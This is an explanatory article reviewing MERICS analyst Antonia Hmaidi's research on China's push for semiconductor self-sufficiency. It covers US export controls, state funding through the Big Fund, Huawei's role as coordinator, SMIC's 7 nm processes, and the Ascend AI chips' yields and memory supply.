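# Antonia Hmaidi's assessment of China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency

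## Who Antonia Hmaidi is and how chips are made

Antonia Hmaidi studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Much of her work examines how far China can make its own semiconductors, the chips that process and store data in everything from washing machines to the computers that train AI models. Chinese governments have wanted this for decades but have missed their own targets. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for Chinese factories to supply 40 percent of the chips used in the country by 2020. In *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Hmaidi (2024) reports that the actual share that year was 16 percent. Since 2019 the United States has restricted sales of chips and chipmaking technology, first to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and then to China as a whole, and Beijing has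 come to treat its dependence on foreign suppliers as a security problem.

Hmaidi studied East Asian politics and economics in Bochum and Beijing and international relations in Geneva and New Delhi. Before joining MERICS, she worked at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, at Germany's development agency GIZ, at the foreign-policy institute SWP and as a journalist in Asia. According to MERICS, she works on the geopolitics of technology, Chinese self-reliance in semiconductors, operating systems and internet infrastructure, and Chinese hacking campaigns. She also leads the institute's data task force. Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, listed her as a MERICS analyst in 2022. By mid-2026 she was co-head of the institute's science, technology and innovation program with Rebecca Arcesati, according to the MERICS staff list.

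In September 2024, Hmaidi became project lead of the China Tech Observatory, which follows Chinese progress in six fields, including semiconductors. The German research ministry is funding it with about €460,000 over three years, according to MERICS (2024). The minister at the time presented the Observatory as a tool for judging the risks of scientific cooperation with China. The writing reflects that purpose and tends to end with advice to European governments.

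### Her texts and her evidence

Five texts carry most of what Hmaidi has published on chips.

- April 2024: the brief on Huawei, by Hmaidi alone, which MERICS published with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. She had presented the analysis in Berlin the previous September. Her central idea is the "national team", a group of companies to which the Chinese state gives strategic tasks under a lead company. In chips, she argues, Huawei leads.
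- September 2024: *Profile: Huawei*, a short portrait for the Observatory. The copy on the Observatory's pages shows no name in its text, but MERICS's *Digital China* listing credits Hmaidi alone.
- February 2025: *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, with her colleague Wendy Chang, a computer scientist. It deals with a US plan for worldwide quotas on AI chips, which the Trump administration later repealed.
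- July 2025: *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi. No chapter has a byline of its own, so its findings on chips belong to all three.
- June 2026: *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot to AI chips*, a comment under Hmaidi's name. She expects Chinese companies to use the worldwide memory shortage to win customers abroad, and urges Europe to avoid a new dependency.

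MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* listing, which runs to 31 July 2026, also has several shorter comments by Hmaidi, including one from May 2024 on how gradual US restrictions help China work around them and one from March 2025 on Nvidia's lead in the Chinese market for AI chips. Her other 2026 work in the listing covers satellites, military research and economic security. Chang wrote some MERICS comments on chips that readers might take for Hmaidi's, including those on Chinese substitutes for foreign AI chips (December 2025) and on Beijing's acceptance of Nvidia's H200 (March 2026). The Observatory's main page on semiconductors is unsigned.

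Hmaidi works from published material. The Huawei brief has a little over sixty notes, which cite Chinese tax notices and policy documents, Chinese trade news, company and institute web pages, Western newspapers, think-tank studies and a scholarly book on Huawei. She uses trade news for details such as Huawei's 2022 patent on a light source for chipmaking. She relies on Bloomberg and other press reports for the claim that senior officials in Beijing ordered Huawei to lead the national team.

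This kind of evidence is good for establishing that a product exists or that an investment took place, but much weaker for establishing who made the product, in which factory, and how many of the chips worked. Hmaidi often points out these limits herself. She considers it clear that the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone came from an advanced Chinese production process, but unclear whether Huawei or its partner SMIC owned the factory. She treats 2023 press reports of a new Chinese lithography machine as unconfirmed.

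Secrecy makes this worse, and Hmaidi thinks US policy contributes to it. Exports to organisations on the US Entity List need a licence, which officials often refuse. A listed company has a reason to hide its achievements, since visible success may bring further restrictions. Huawei largely left the Mate 60 Pro out of a product show held within weeks of the phone's release, and Hmaidi cites reports that the company builds factories under other companies' names. The Chinese state has also become more secretive. In *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher* (2025), she notes that the science ministry had renamed its Department of Basic Research "Department I", and that many social media posts about Huawei's progress in AI chips had disappeared within about a month.

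That doesn't justify raising every estimate, though, because companies that depend partly on subsidies also have reasons to exaggerate, and Chinese commentators celebrated the same phone that Huawei was playing down. Some figures also have to be checked against their sources. Chang and colleagues cite Hmaidi's 2024 brief for the claim that Huawei has access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity, but the University of California edition of the brief does not contain that figure.

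### From design to finished chip

An AI processor, the kind of chip at the centre of the dispute, starts as a design. Most design companies are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. Their engineers first need an instruction set architecture, the list of basic commands that the processor can carry out. Intel in the United States owns the rights to x86, the usual choice for desktop and laptop computers. ARM, a British company with a Japanese owner, licenses the one that dominates phones. A third, RISC-V, is open source, so no single company can withdraw it. An AI processor has specialised circuits for the heavy arithmetic, but the same companies also need ordinary processors to run alongside it.

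The engineers then turn the design into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nobody can do this by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place the transistors, route the wires between them, and check that the result will work before anyone pays to make it. Hmaidi names three dominant suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all Western and dependent on US technology. Washington can therefore control access to EDA software, even when the designers are Chinese.

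The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan is the world leader, and SMIC is China's most advanced. A foundry's factories, or fabs, build the circuits in layers on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. For each patterned layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask and lenses (or, in the newest machines, off mirrors) to print the pattern onto the coating. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and other machines etch the exposed material, implant atoms that alter its electrical behaviour, or deposit a new film. The cycle repeats dozens of times, and an advanced wafer spends months in the fab.

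How fine a pattern can the machine print? For a dense row of lines, the limit in one exposure is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and place water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and usually have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. In practice, the half-pitches that fabs print are somewhat larger than these limits.

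These numbers differ from the node names, such as 7 nm or 3 nm, under which the industry sells its processes. A node name is a label for a generation of manufacturing. A smaller number means a newer generation, generally with more transistors in the same area, but the number stopped being a physical measurement long ago. In TSMC's 7 nm process, for example, the closest metal lines are about 40 nm apart, a half-pitch of 20 nm, which EUV can print in one pass but DUV cannot.

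A fab without EUV can still make finer features by multiple patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. For instance, it can print every second line first and then the lines between them, so that the combined pattern is finer than any single exposure allows. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips, in 2018, with DUV machines alone. But each extra pass takes time on costly machines and needs further etching, and the passes must line up to within a few nanometres. Mistakes lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Losing access to EUV therefore makes each further step more expensive and less reliable, but sets no sharp limit on what a country can make. Much of the disagreement about China's prospects is over how quickly these difficulties grow.

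Only three companies in the world sold chipmaking lithography machines on any scale when Hmaidi wrote in 2024: ASML in the Netherlands, and Canon and Nikon in Japan. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never been able to sell one to China. ASML's position is hard to copy because each machine draws on hundreds of specialised suppliers, according to the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*. Chinese fabs also depend on foreign suppliers for other equipment. The Californian companies Applied Materials and Lam Research supply machines for depositing and etching films, and SMIC used their equipment to make a 7 nm chip for Huawei in 2023, according to unnamed sources in a press report relayed by China Economic Review. The United States and its allies make over 90 percent of chipmaking equipment, according to FPRI's *Breaking the Circuit* (2024).

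Materials get less attention. Japan leads in photoresist. Chang and colleagues list chemicals, along with lithography, among China's critical dependencies in this step. Fabs also need helium, mainly for cooling, and about 30 percent of the world's supply comes from Qatar. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted that supply in 2026, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect domestic users, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors* page.

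The stage after fabrication is called the back end. Workers and machines test the wafer, cut it into bare chips called dies, mount the good ones on a base with electrical contacts, seal them and test them again. Chang and colleagues describe China as a world leader in contract assembly and testing, and they name no critical foreign dependency for ordinary packaging.

But an AI processor needs more than ordinary packaging. It spends much of its time moving data, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, right beside it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor so closely that they work as one unit. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. In mid-2025 Chang and colleagues judged that China could not yet obtain HBM from its own companies and that its packaging plants, built for simpler products,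 still had to adapt.

Most chips don't need EUV. Cars, machines and household appliances run largely on mature chips, also called legacy chips, which are made with older processes. Mature chips include much ordinary memory, both DRAM, which holds data while a device is running, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. China already makes mature chips in large volumes, with help from the Big Fund, the central government's chip investment fund, which began in 2014 and was raised in three phases. China's overall self-sufficiency rate can therefore rise a good deal while its supply of AI processors stays tight.

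### US measures up to 2024

MERICS's publications disagree on some dates. The Observatory's timeline puts Huawei's listing in January 2019, while Hmaidi and Chang put it in 2018. The timeline also dates the October 2023 controls to September. US government documents and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, support the following sequence.

- 16 May 2019: the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security places Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that falls under US export rules. The official text, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), appeared on 21 May.
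- 15 May 2020: the bureau widens its foreign-produced direct product rule. As the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises it, the rule now covers certain semiconductor items made abroad with designated US technology or software and destined for Huawei or 114 listed affiliates. This cuts Huawei off from TSMC, which had made its most advanced chips.
- 7 October 2022: Washington introduces controls on China as a whole. They stop companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains, and they restrict design software and chipmaking equipment. For processors the threshold lies at the 14/16 nm node, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.
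- October 2023: the first tightening, which CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* dates together with the next one. It also catches the H800, a chip that Nvidia had been selling to Chinese customers.
- December 2024: the second tightening, which adds high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment.

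## State funding and Huawei's role in coordinating the industry

Hmaidi opens her Huawei brief by noting that China missed its 2020 target of 40 percent, reaching a share of 16 percent. By her account, Beijing had raised the target to 58 percent in 2019. She takes these figures from a column in TechNode (2022) by Stewart Randall, a consultant to Western technology companies in East Asia.

The 58 percent target existed, but the 40 percent figure was probably never a target for chips alone. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes an economy-wide goal of 70 percent for "core basic components and key basic materials". The South China Morning Post reported that a former Chinese industry minister gave 40 percent as the 2020 target for key components in general. The chip targets are in a separate technical roadmap,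 which Kim and VerWey (2019) examined in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*. The roadmap's 2015 edition set targets of 49 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2030. A revised edition, published in early 2018 rather than 2019, raised them to 58 and 80 percent. A think tank under China's cabinet issued the roadmap, and its goals were non-binding.

The 16 percent comes from the market research firm IC Insights, which valued the chips made in China in 2020 at $22.7 billion, or 15.9 percent of a $143.4 billion market, according to Semiconductor Digest. The newest comparable figures, from TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), are a forecast for 2025 of $33.6 billion in production and a $183.0 billion market. China's share would be about 18 percent, two and a half points higher than in 2020.

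These rates include fabs in China that belong to foreign companies such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Without them, the share falls by more than half. Companies headquartered in China made only $8.3 billion worth of chips in 2020, which IC Insights put at 5.9 percent of the market. Tiffert puts the 2021 share at about 6.6 percent in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*. The lower figure is more useful to a government worried about foreign pressure, because foreign owners may have to follow US rules even inside China.

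Comparing 16 percent with the 58 percent target probably exaggerates the failure. The roadmap assumed that China met 33 percent of its demand in 2016, while IC Insights found only 15.3 percent in 2018, so the two figures were clearly calculated differently. Demand is also hard to define. A chip in a phone that a Chinese factory assembles for export counts as Chinese demand, and Kim and VerWey note that the market would be much smaller without such chips. Blaugher and colleagues expected China to buy about 30 percent of its chips from local manufacturers by the end of 2025. That figure can't belong to the same series, since it is higher than the TechInsights share for all fabs in China, including foreign ones.

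### The Big Fund

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies and plans to sell them later, so it works more like an investment company than a subsidy office. The fund that began in 2014 planned to invest until 2019 and sell its holdings over the following five years. A separate firm, Sino IC Capital, manages the assets.

Almost all the money comes from the state. The finance ministry and an arm of the China Development Bank set up the 2014 fund, with backing from state-owned companies such as China Tobacco and China Mobile, according to the South China Morning Post. The 2024 fund has 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) found in the company register that the finance ministry holds 17.4 percent and the development bank's arm 10.5 percent. Six large state-owned banks pledged CNY 114 billion, a third of the total, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024).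 Caixin's commentary *China's 'Big Fund III' Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) describes a conflict between the investors, who want returns, and chip manufacturers, which struggle to make profits.

Lim (2024), in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, gives the size of each phase. The purposes in the table combine descriptions by Chang and colleagues, MERICS and Tom's Hardware.

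| Phase began | Capital (CNY billion) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | Build manufacturing capacity and rely less on foreign foundries and memory suppliers |
| 2019 | 204.1 | Strengthen weak steps in the supply chain, including equipment |
| 2024 | 344 | Make the supply chain independent, with AI chips and high-end equipment as the expected priorities |

The three phases add up to CNY 686.8 billion, which matches the "more than CNY 686 billion" on MERICS's semiconductor page. This is the capital the phases raised, though MERICS describes it as invested. By Randall's count, the 2019 fund had invested only CNY 86.9 billion by August 2022. The page's timeline also overstates the 2019 and 2024 funds tenfold, at CNY 2 trillion and CNY 3.4 trillion. The euro amounts beside them, 25.6 billion and 44.3 billion, fit the correct figures of roughly CNY 200 billion and CNY 344 billion.

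Much of the state funding went to fabs. Chang and colleagues write that the 2019 fund was supposed to concentrate on China's weak points but, like its predecessor, spent heavily on manufacturing. According to Randall's figures, the 2014 fund put about CNY 30 billion into foundries and 19 billion into memory, but only 2 billion into equipment. By mid-2022, the 2019 fund had put CNY 55 billion into foundries and around half a billion into equipment. For comparison, ASML alone spent the equivalent of CNY 17.7 billion on research and development in 2021.

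Some of this imbalance is natural, because a fab costs far more than an equipment laboratory. More of the 2019 fund's money may also have gone to equipment and materials later, since the market research firm TrendForce puts their share of the fund at around 10 percent. TrendForce also reports that the 2024 fund has backed Nantong Crystal, which makes synthetic quartz for lithography masks.

Chang and colleagues call the results of state funding mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip conglomerate and one of the largest recipients, collapsed, while SMIC and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the country's top memory maker, came to dominate Chinese chipmaking. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of the Big Fund, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had managed its money. Lim reports that prosecutors later charged the former chief executive of Sino IC Capital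 with bribery.

Randall sharply criticises the targets and the waste but still counts most of the 2014 fund's biggest investments as successes. One possible explanation is that money works best where a company can buy the technology it lacks. SMIC and YMTC could fill their fabs with imported machines, but a Chinese equipment maker has to develop what ASML or Applied Materials will not sell to it, and such companies got little help for most of the fund's history. Blaugher and colleagues likewise find that China tended to miss its targets where a few foreign companies held specialised intellectual property.

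### Local governments, tax breaks and the stock market

The Big Fund is only part of the state's support. Blaugher and colleagues put all state-led investment in chips at more than $150 billion between 2014 and 2024, including money from the provinces. In comments to the US government, the US Semiconductor Industry Association also lists cheap loans from state banks, grants, lower utility rates and free or discounted land (SIA 2025). The association represents American competitors of Chinese chip companies, so it has an incentive to list as many forms of support as it can. Hmaidi mentions exemptions from corporate income tax and a tax credit for research, and Tiffert describes a 2020 package that added tariff relief on imported materials and equipment and faster reviews for companies that wanted to sell shares.

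Tiffert also cites OECD estimates that state subsidies from 2014 to 2018 equaled 40 percent of SMIC's revenue and 30 percent of Unigroup's, compared with about 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Local officials took the largest risks, often without much knowledge of the industry. In 2017, one district government put more than CNY 2 billion into Dehuai Semiconductor, when the district's annual budget was CNY 2.56 billion. Wuhan's government backed Wuhan Hongxin, whose founders had no experience with chips but planned to make chips as advanced as 7 nm and hired a well-known TSMC veteran as chief executive. The company shut down in 2021 without having sold a chip.

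The city of Hefei did much better with ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest maker of DRAM. CXMT took nearly a decade to make a profit, and the research firm SemiAnalysis credits part of its success to local and central government support, with Hefei as a leading example. Few cities can still support a company for that long. MERICS wrote in September 2026 that local governments are short of money while the goals have grown more ambitious, and chipmakers are turning to the stock market instead. Shenzhen started a CNY 5 billion chip fund in October 2025, but a single share sale in the industry can raise more than ten times as much.

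In its July 2026 share sale, CXMT offered 6.69 billion new shares, about a tenth of its enlarged capital, at CNY 8.66 each, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). Deloitte, which assisted with the listing, says the sale raised CNY 57.9 billion. MERICS reports CNY 66.6 billion, which is the total if the underwriters also used their full option to sell extra shares. The price rose 466 percent on the first day, which valued CXMT at CNY 3.28 trillion and made it the most valuable company on China's domestic exchanges, according to Ma and Tao's *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

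That price is a poor guide to what the company is worth, since investors could trade only 6.73 percent of the shares, according to *Chipmaker CXMT vaults to top of China's valuation with 466% surge*. The timing was also exceptional, as a worldwide memory shortage had lifted CXMT's first-quarter revenue by more than 700 percent from a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). YMTC's parent company wants to follow with a CNY 33 billion share sale. The Shanghai exchange accepted its application in August, which starts a review but is not approval, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*. Memory makers can raise money this way while prices are high. A company years away from a working lithography machine may find investors much less eager and may still need state funding.

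### Huawei as leader of the national team

The main thesis of Hmaidi's brief is that Huawei coordinates these companies. The Entity List cut Huawei off from foreign suppliers early, so it had to find or create Chinese ones for almost everything. In her account, it now acts as an integrator by investing in suppliers, developing design software with them and putting their parts into its own products. She compares it to Samsung, a conglomerate that can use profits from some businesses to cover losses in others for years. Other companies have narrower tasks. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, are reportedly responsible for developing RISC-V.

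The best evidence for Huawei's coordinating role is its investments. Hubble, the investment arm it founded in 2019, invested in 28 chip-related companies in 2021 alone. MERICS's 2024 profile counts 97 companies of all kinds. Nikkei Asia's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*, from late 2025, counts more than 60 in semiconductors, backed through Hubble and other vehicles. The stakes can be very small, such as 2 percent of the packaging-materials maker HHCK and 4 percent of Vertilite, which makes optical chips. Stakes this small don't give Huawei control, but its orders may influence a small supplier more than its shareholder votes do.

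Hmaidi's account of the Shenzhen city government's role comes from a December 2023 Bloomberg investigation. A city-backed fund, the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, invested in three chip manufacturers, a chip developer and a materials and machinery company, all helping Huawei build a Chinese supply network. Chang and colleagues add that Hubble and the Shenzhen fund have invested together in many companies. This part of the account is fairly reliable because shareholdings can usually be traced in company registers.

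The claims about state orders and secret factories are much weaker:

- Hmaidi cites no official document for the order from Beijing that Bloomberg and others reported. In AI there was a public announcement, at a Shanghai conference in 2019, that named Huawei a national champion.
- She writes that Huawei "reportedly" received CNY 215 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments from 2021 onwards, to build fabs or help others build them. Her source is one article on the trade news site Light Reading. The sum is larger than the whole 2019 phase of the Big Fund, and SMIC's subsidies in 2022 were CNY 1.95 billion. It may be right, but a number this large needs better evidence.
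- For the claim that Huawei was building or supporting five fabs under other companies' names, such as Fujian Jinhua, she cites two technology news sites. Their articles appeared two days apart in August 2023 and may go back to the same report.

Huawei presents itself as an ordinary private company, a description that Hmaidi finds less and less credible. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2023 that his engineers could now replace many foreign products, and that March one of its chairmen named self-sufficiency in hardware, software and chip development as the company's goal. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2025, the chief scientist of a research institute that Huawei runs with local universities told visitors that the United States was locking down AI chip technology and that China depended "primarily on Huawei's Ascend", the company's line of AI processors. People around Huawei are thus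 willing to claim a leading role in public, but they attribute it to US pressure rather than to an order from Beijing.

Later events have made the network easier to see. In March 2025 SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, showed 13 types of machine at a trade fair in its first big public appearance, according to MERICS. Nikkei Asia found that companies in Hubble's portfolio were buying competitors and building plants. HHCK, for example, took over a larger Chinese rival for CNY 1.6 billion. Huawei was not openly involved in these deals. Empyrean, a leading Chinese maker of design software, has no investment from Huawei but works closely with it, an unnamed source told Nikkei. These reports do not establish who, if anyone, directed the companies.

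The thesis that Huawei coordinates the industry fits memory chips less well. CXMT developed with support from Hefei and YMTC with support from the Big Fund, and both have turned to the stock market for more funding. The evidence that Huawei organises the supply chain behind its own products is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it leads the whole Chinese chip industry.

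## What Chinese companies can design and manufacture

The money and coordination have brought uneven results. Chinese companies do best in areas that don't need the most advanced lithography: packaging and testing, mature chips and ordinary memory.

Packaging is the oldest of these strengths. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have gained experience and scale from decades of assembling and testing chips for foreign companies, according to a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends.

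MERICS wrote in 2025 that China already had the world's largest capacity for making mature chips and that Chinese companies had committed to doubling it between 2023 and 2030. Companies can still delay or cancel planned fabs, but sales so far support the plans. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) cites the research firm Rhodium Group's estimate that China has about 30 percent of the world market for these chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

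John Lee, a consultant whom DW interviewed, predicted that Chinese expansion would push world prices down. At SMIC, however, strong demand has so far pushed prices up. Customers in China accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

### Memory and the warning to Europe

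China's share of the world DRAM market rose from 0.6 to 5 percent in four years, according to MERICS, mostly because of CXMT, now the fourth-largest maker. CXMT has mainly sold older types such as DDR4. In September 2026, two months after its record share sale, it announced mass production of a new generation of DRAM, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

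The memory in Huawei's phones is also evidence of progress. Hmaidi noted that the Mate 60 Pro, released in 2023, used stockpiled South Korean memory chips. In 2026 SemiAnalysis opened several of Huawei's later Mate 80 Pro Max phones and found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) places CXMT's process about one generation behind the Samsung process identified in a sister model.

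YMTC, which makes NAND flash, is growing too. It was already building one fab when it announced two more in April 2026, and it expects to more than double its capacity by 2027.

In a June 2026 comment for MERICS, Hmaidi warns that European manufacturers under pressure to cut costs may respond to the worldwide memory shortage by switching whole product lines to the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC. She attributes the shortage to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moving production to memory for AI chips, which earns them more but leaves less of the ordinary memory used in cars, industrial machines and medical equipment. Europe makes no memory of its own, and the European Chips Act, the EU's support programme for the industry, concentrates on logic and power chips.

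Hmaidi wants European governments to update the Chips Act, support a reliable long-term supply of mature chips, and give companies incentives not to create new dependencies. In the comment, Hmaidi also advises companies to stockpile memory and keep Western chips certified and in use so they can switch back. The comment's example of sudden disruption is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia in September 2025 because it feared the company was moving operations and intellectual property to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers ran short of simple, cheap parts.

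A 5 percent share of DRAM is still far too small to create a dependency. The risk is greatest in the older memory types that other makers are abandoning, because CXMT's share of those could grow much larger than its overall share. But CXMT may be tempted to abandon them too. Epoch AI expects HBM to rise from 9 percent of CXMT's DRAM production in 2026 to more than 30 percent by 2030. If CXMT does abandon the older types, European buyers could face a shortage even without a political dispute.

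### Design

Chinese companies can design very advanced chips. In May 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi announced its own 3 nm-class processor, which is too advanced for any Chinese fab to make. But most designers depend on foreign tools and on ARM's instruction set.

In the key findings of the brief, Hmaidi wrongly describes an instruction set architecture as "the software for executing chip production". An instruction set is a list of commands for a processor, not software, and has nothing to do with running a fab. It is hard to replace because programs compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on a processor that uses another.

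ARM licenses both its instruction set and ready-made designs for processor cores. HiSilicon, Huawei's design company, used the instruction set but developed its own core for the processor in the Mate 60 Pro phone. This makes Huawei less dependent on ARM than a company that licenses finished core designs, although Hmaidi notes that Huawei can no longer use ARM's modern versions.

The open-source RISC-V is the fallback. In 2019 the foundation behind it moved to Switzerland, out of reach of US sanctions. A Beijing institute co-founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences has since published a RISC-V core, Xiangshan, that can run Linux. But in 2024 Hmaidi considered RISC-V too immature for some uses, notably AI, and found that Chinese companies still chose ARM when they could. Even Alibaba, which helps develop RISC-V, made its Yitian 710 server processor compatible with ARM.

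Huawei is an exception to Chang and colleagues' 2025 claim that Chinese designers of AI chips still depended on Western EDA software. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it had developed design tools for 14 nm chips with Chinese partners. Ahmad and Wagner point out that it has since released several phone processors made on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes, while cut off from the main Western EDA suppliers. But they don't think Chinese companies can replace everything Synopsys and Cadence sell. In Huawei's Kirin 9030 they found only one library of standard cells, the small building blocks of a layout, whereas designers using TSMC's comparable process can choose between a compact library and a faster one. They attribute this partly to the weaker Chinese software.

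### SMIC's 7 nm processes

The Mate 60 Pro's processor, the Kirin 9000S, was the first widely noticed sign that SMIC could make advanced chips without EUV. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found features smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm chips. It identified the process as N+2, the second version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. The chip measured 107 square millimetres, about the same as its predecessor, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process.

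SMIC has since moved to N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured its closest metal lines as 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 40 nm in N+2. One round of double patterning can't reach that spacing, so SMIC seems to deposit thin films along the edges of each printed line and then repeat the process, which gives four lines for every one printed. Standard cell height and transistor gate spacing each shrank by 9.5 percent, so the same area holds about 22 percent more cells.

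They estimate that N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. But TechInsights found it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The finished chip is further behind than its density suggests. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and part from the process.

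In December 2024, MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* predicted that SMIC would probably stay at 7 nm until at least 2026. The prediction was correct if SMIC's N+3 process counts as 7 nm, as both TechInsights and SemiAnalysis classify it. SMIC still made real progress within the 7 nm class.

Chinese chip designers have to compete for these production lines. Huawei reportedly has access to up to 70 percent of SMIC's capacity and needs it for phones as well as AI chips. Cambricon, which also designs AI chips, wants to make half a million of them in 2026 and depends on the same lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Competition should ease somewhat as capacity grows. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000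 in 2027. SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry, on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

### Yields and the Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend AI processors depend on fabrication, memory and packaging. TSMC made the original Ascend 910. In 2022 Huawei redesigned it for SMIC as the 910B, which performed better but had fewer cores on a larger die. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of SMIC's limits. The next model, the 910C, combines two 910B dies in one package.

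The 2024 MERICS comment cites unnamed reports that as many as 80 percent of SMIC's 7 nm chips were faulty. If 80 percent were faulty, 100 dies would include 20 good ones, enough for ten 910C processors at two dies each. Epoch AI assumes that packaging succeeds 80 percent of the time, which would leave eight working processors. Each processor also needs 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

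Large dies suffer most from defects. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. To illustrate this, Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70 percent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, a 910C die of about 665 square millimetres would have a yield of 18 percent, close to the reported figure. For the newer Ascend 950, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to 35 percent. More of these smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give over three times as many good ones.

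SMIC doesn't publish its yields. A 2025 calculation on the technology site 3DTested assumed a yield of less than 50 percent for Ascend dies. A more recent report by Tom's Hardware says only that SMIC still gets far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC. It also cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC needs about eight months from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

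Output has grown anyway, although estimates differ widely. Chang and colleagues write that Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024. SemiAnalysis put shipments that year at 507,000 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Many of those processors contained dies made by TSMC. For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million processors. Unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a figure of up to 1.6 million dies, including stock, which would make only about 800,000 processors at two dies each.

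### High-bandwidth memory

By 2026 HBM had replaced SMIC's capacity as the main limit on Ascend production, in Epoch AI's judgment. Before US controls took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how Huawei has adapted:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
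|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary low-power DRAM, possibly from CXMT | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 4 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4 |

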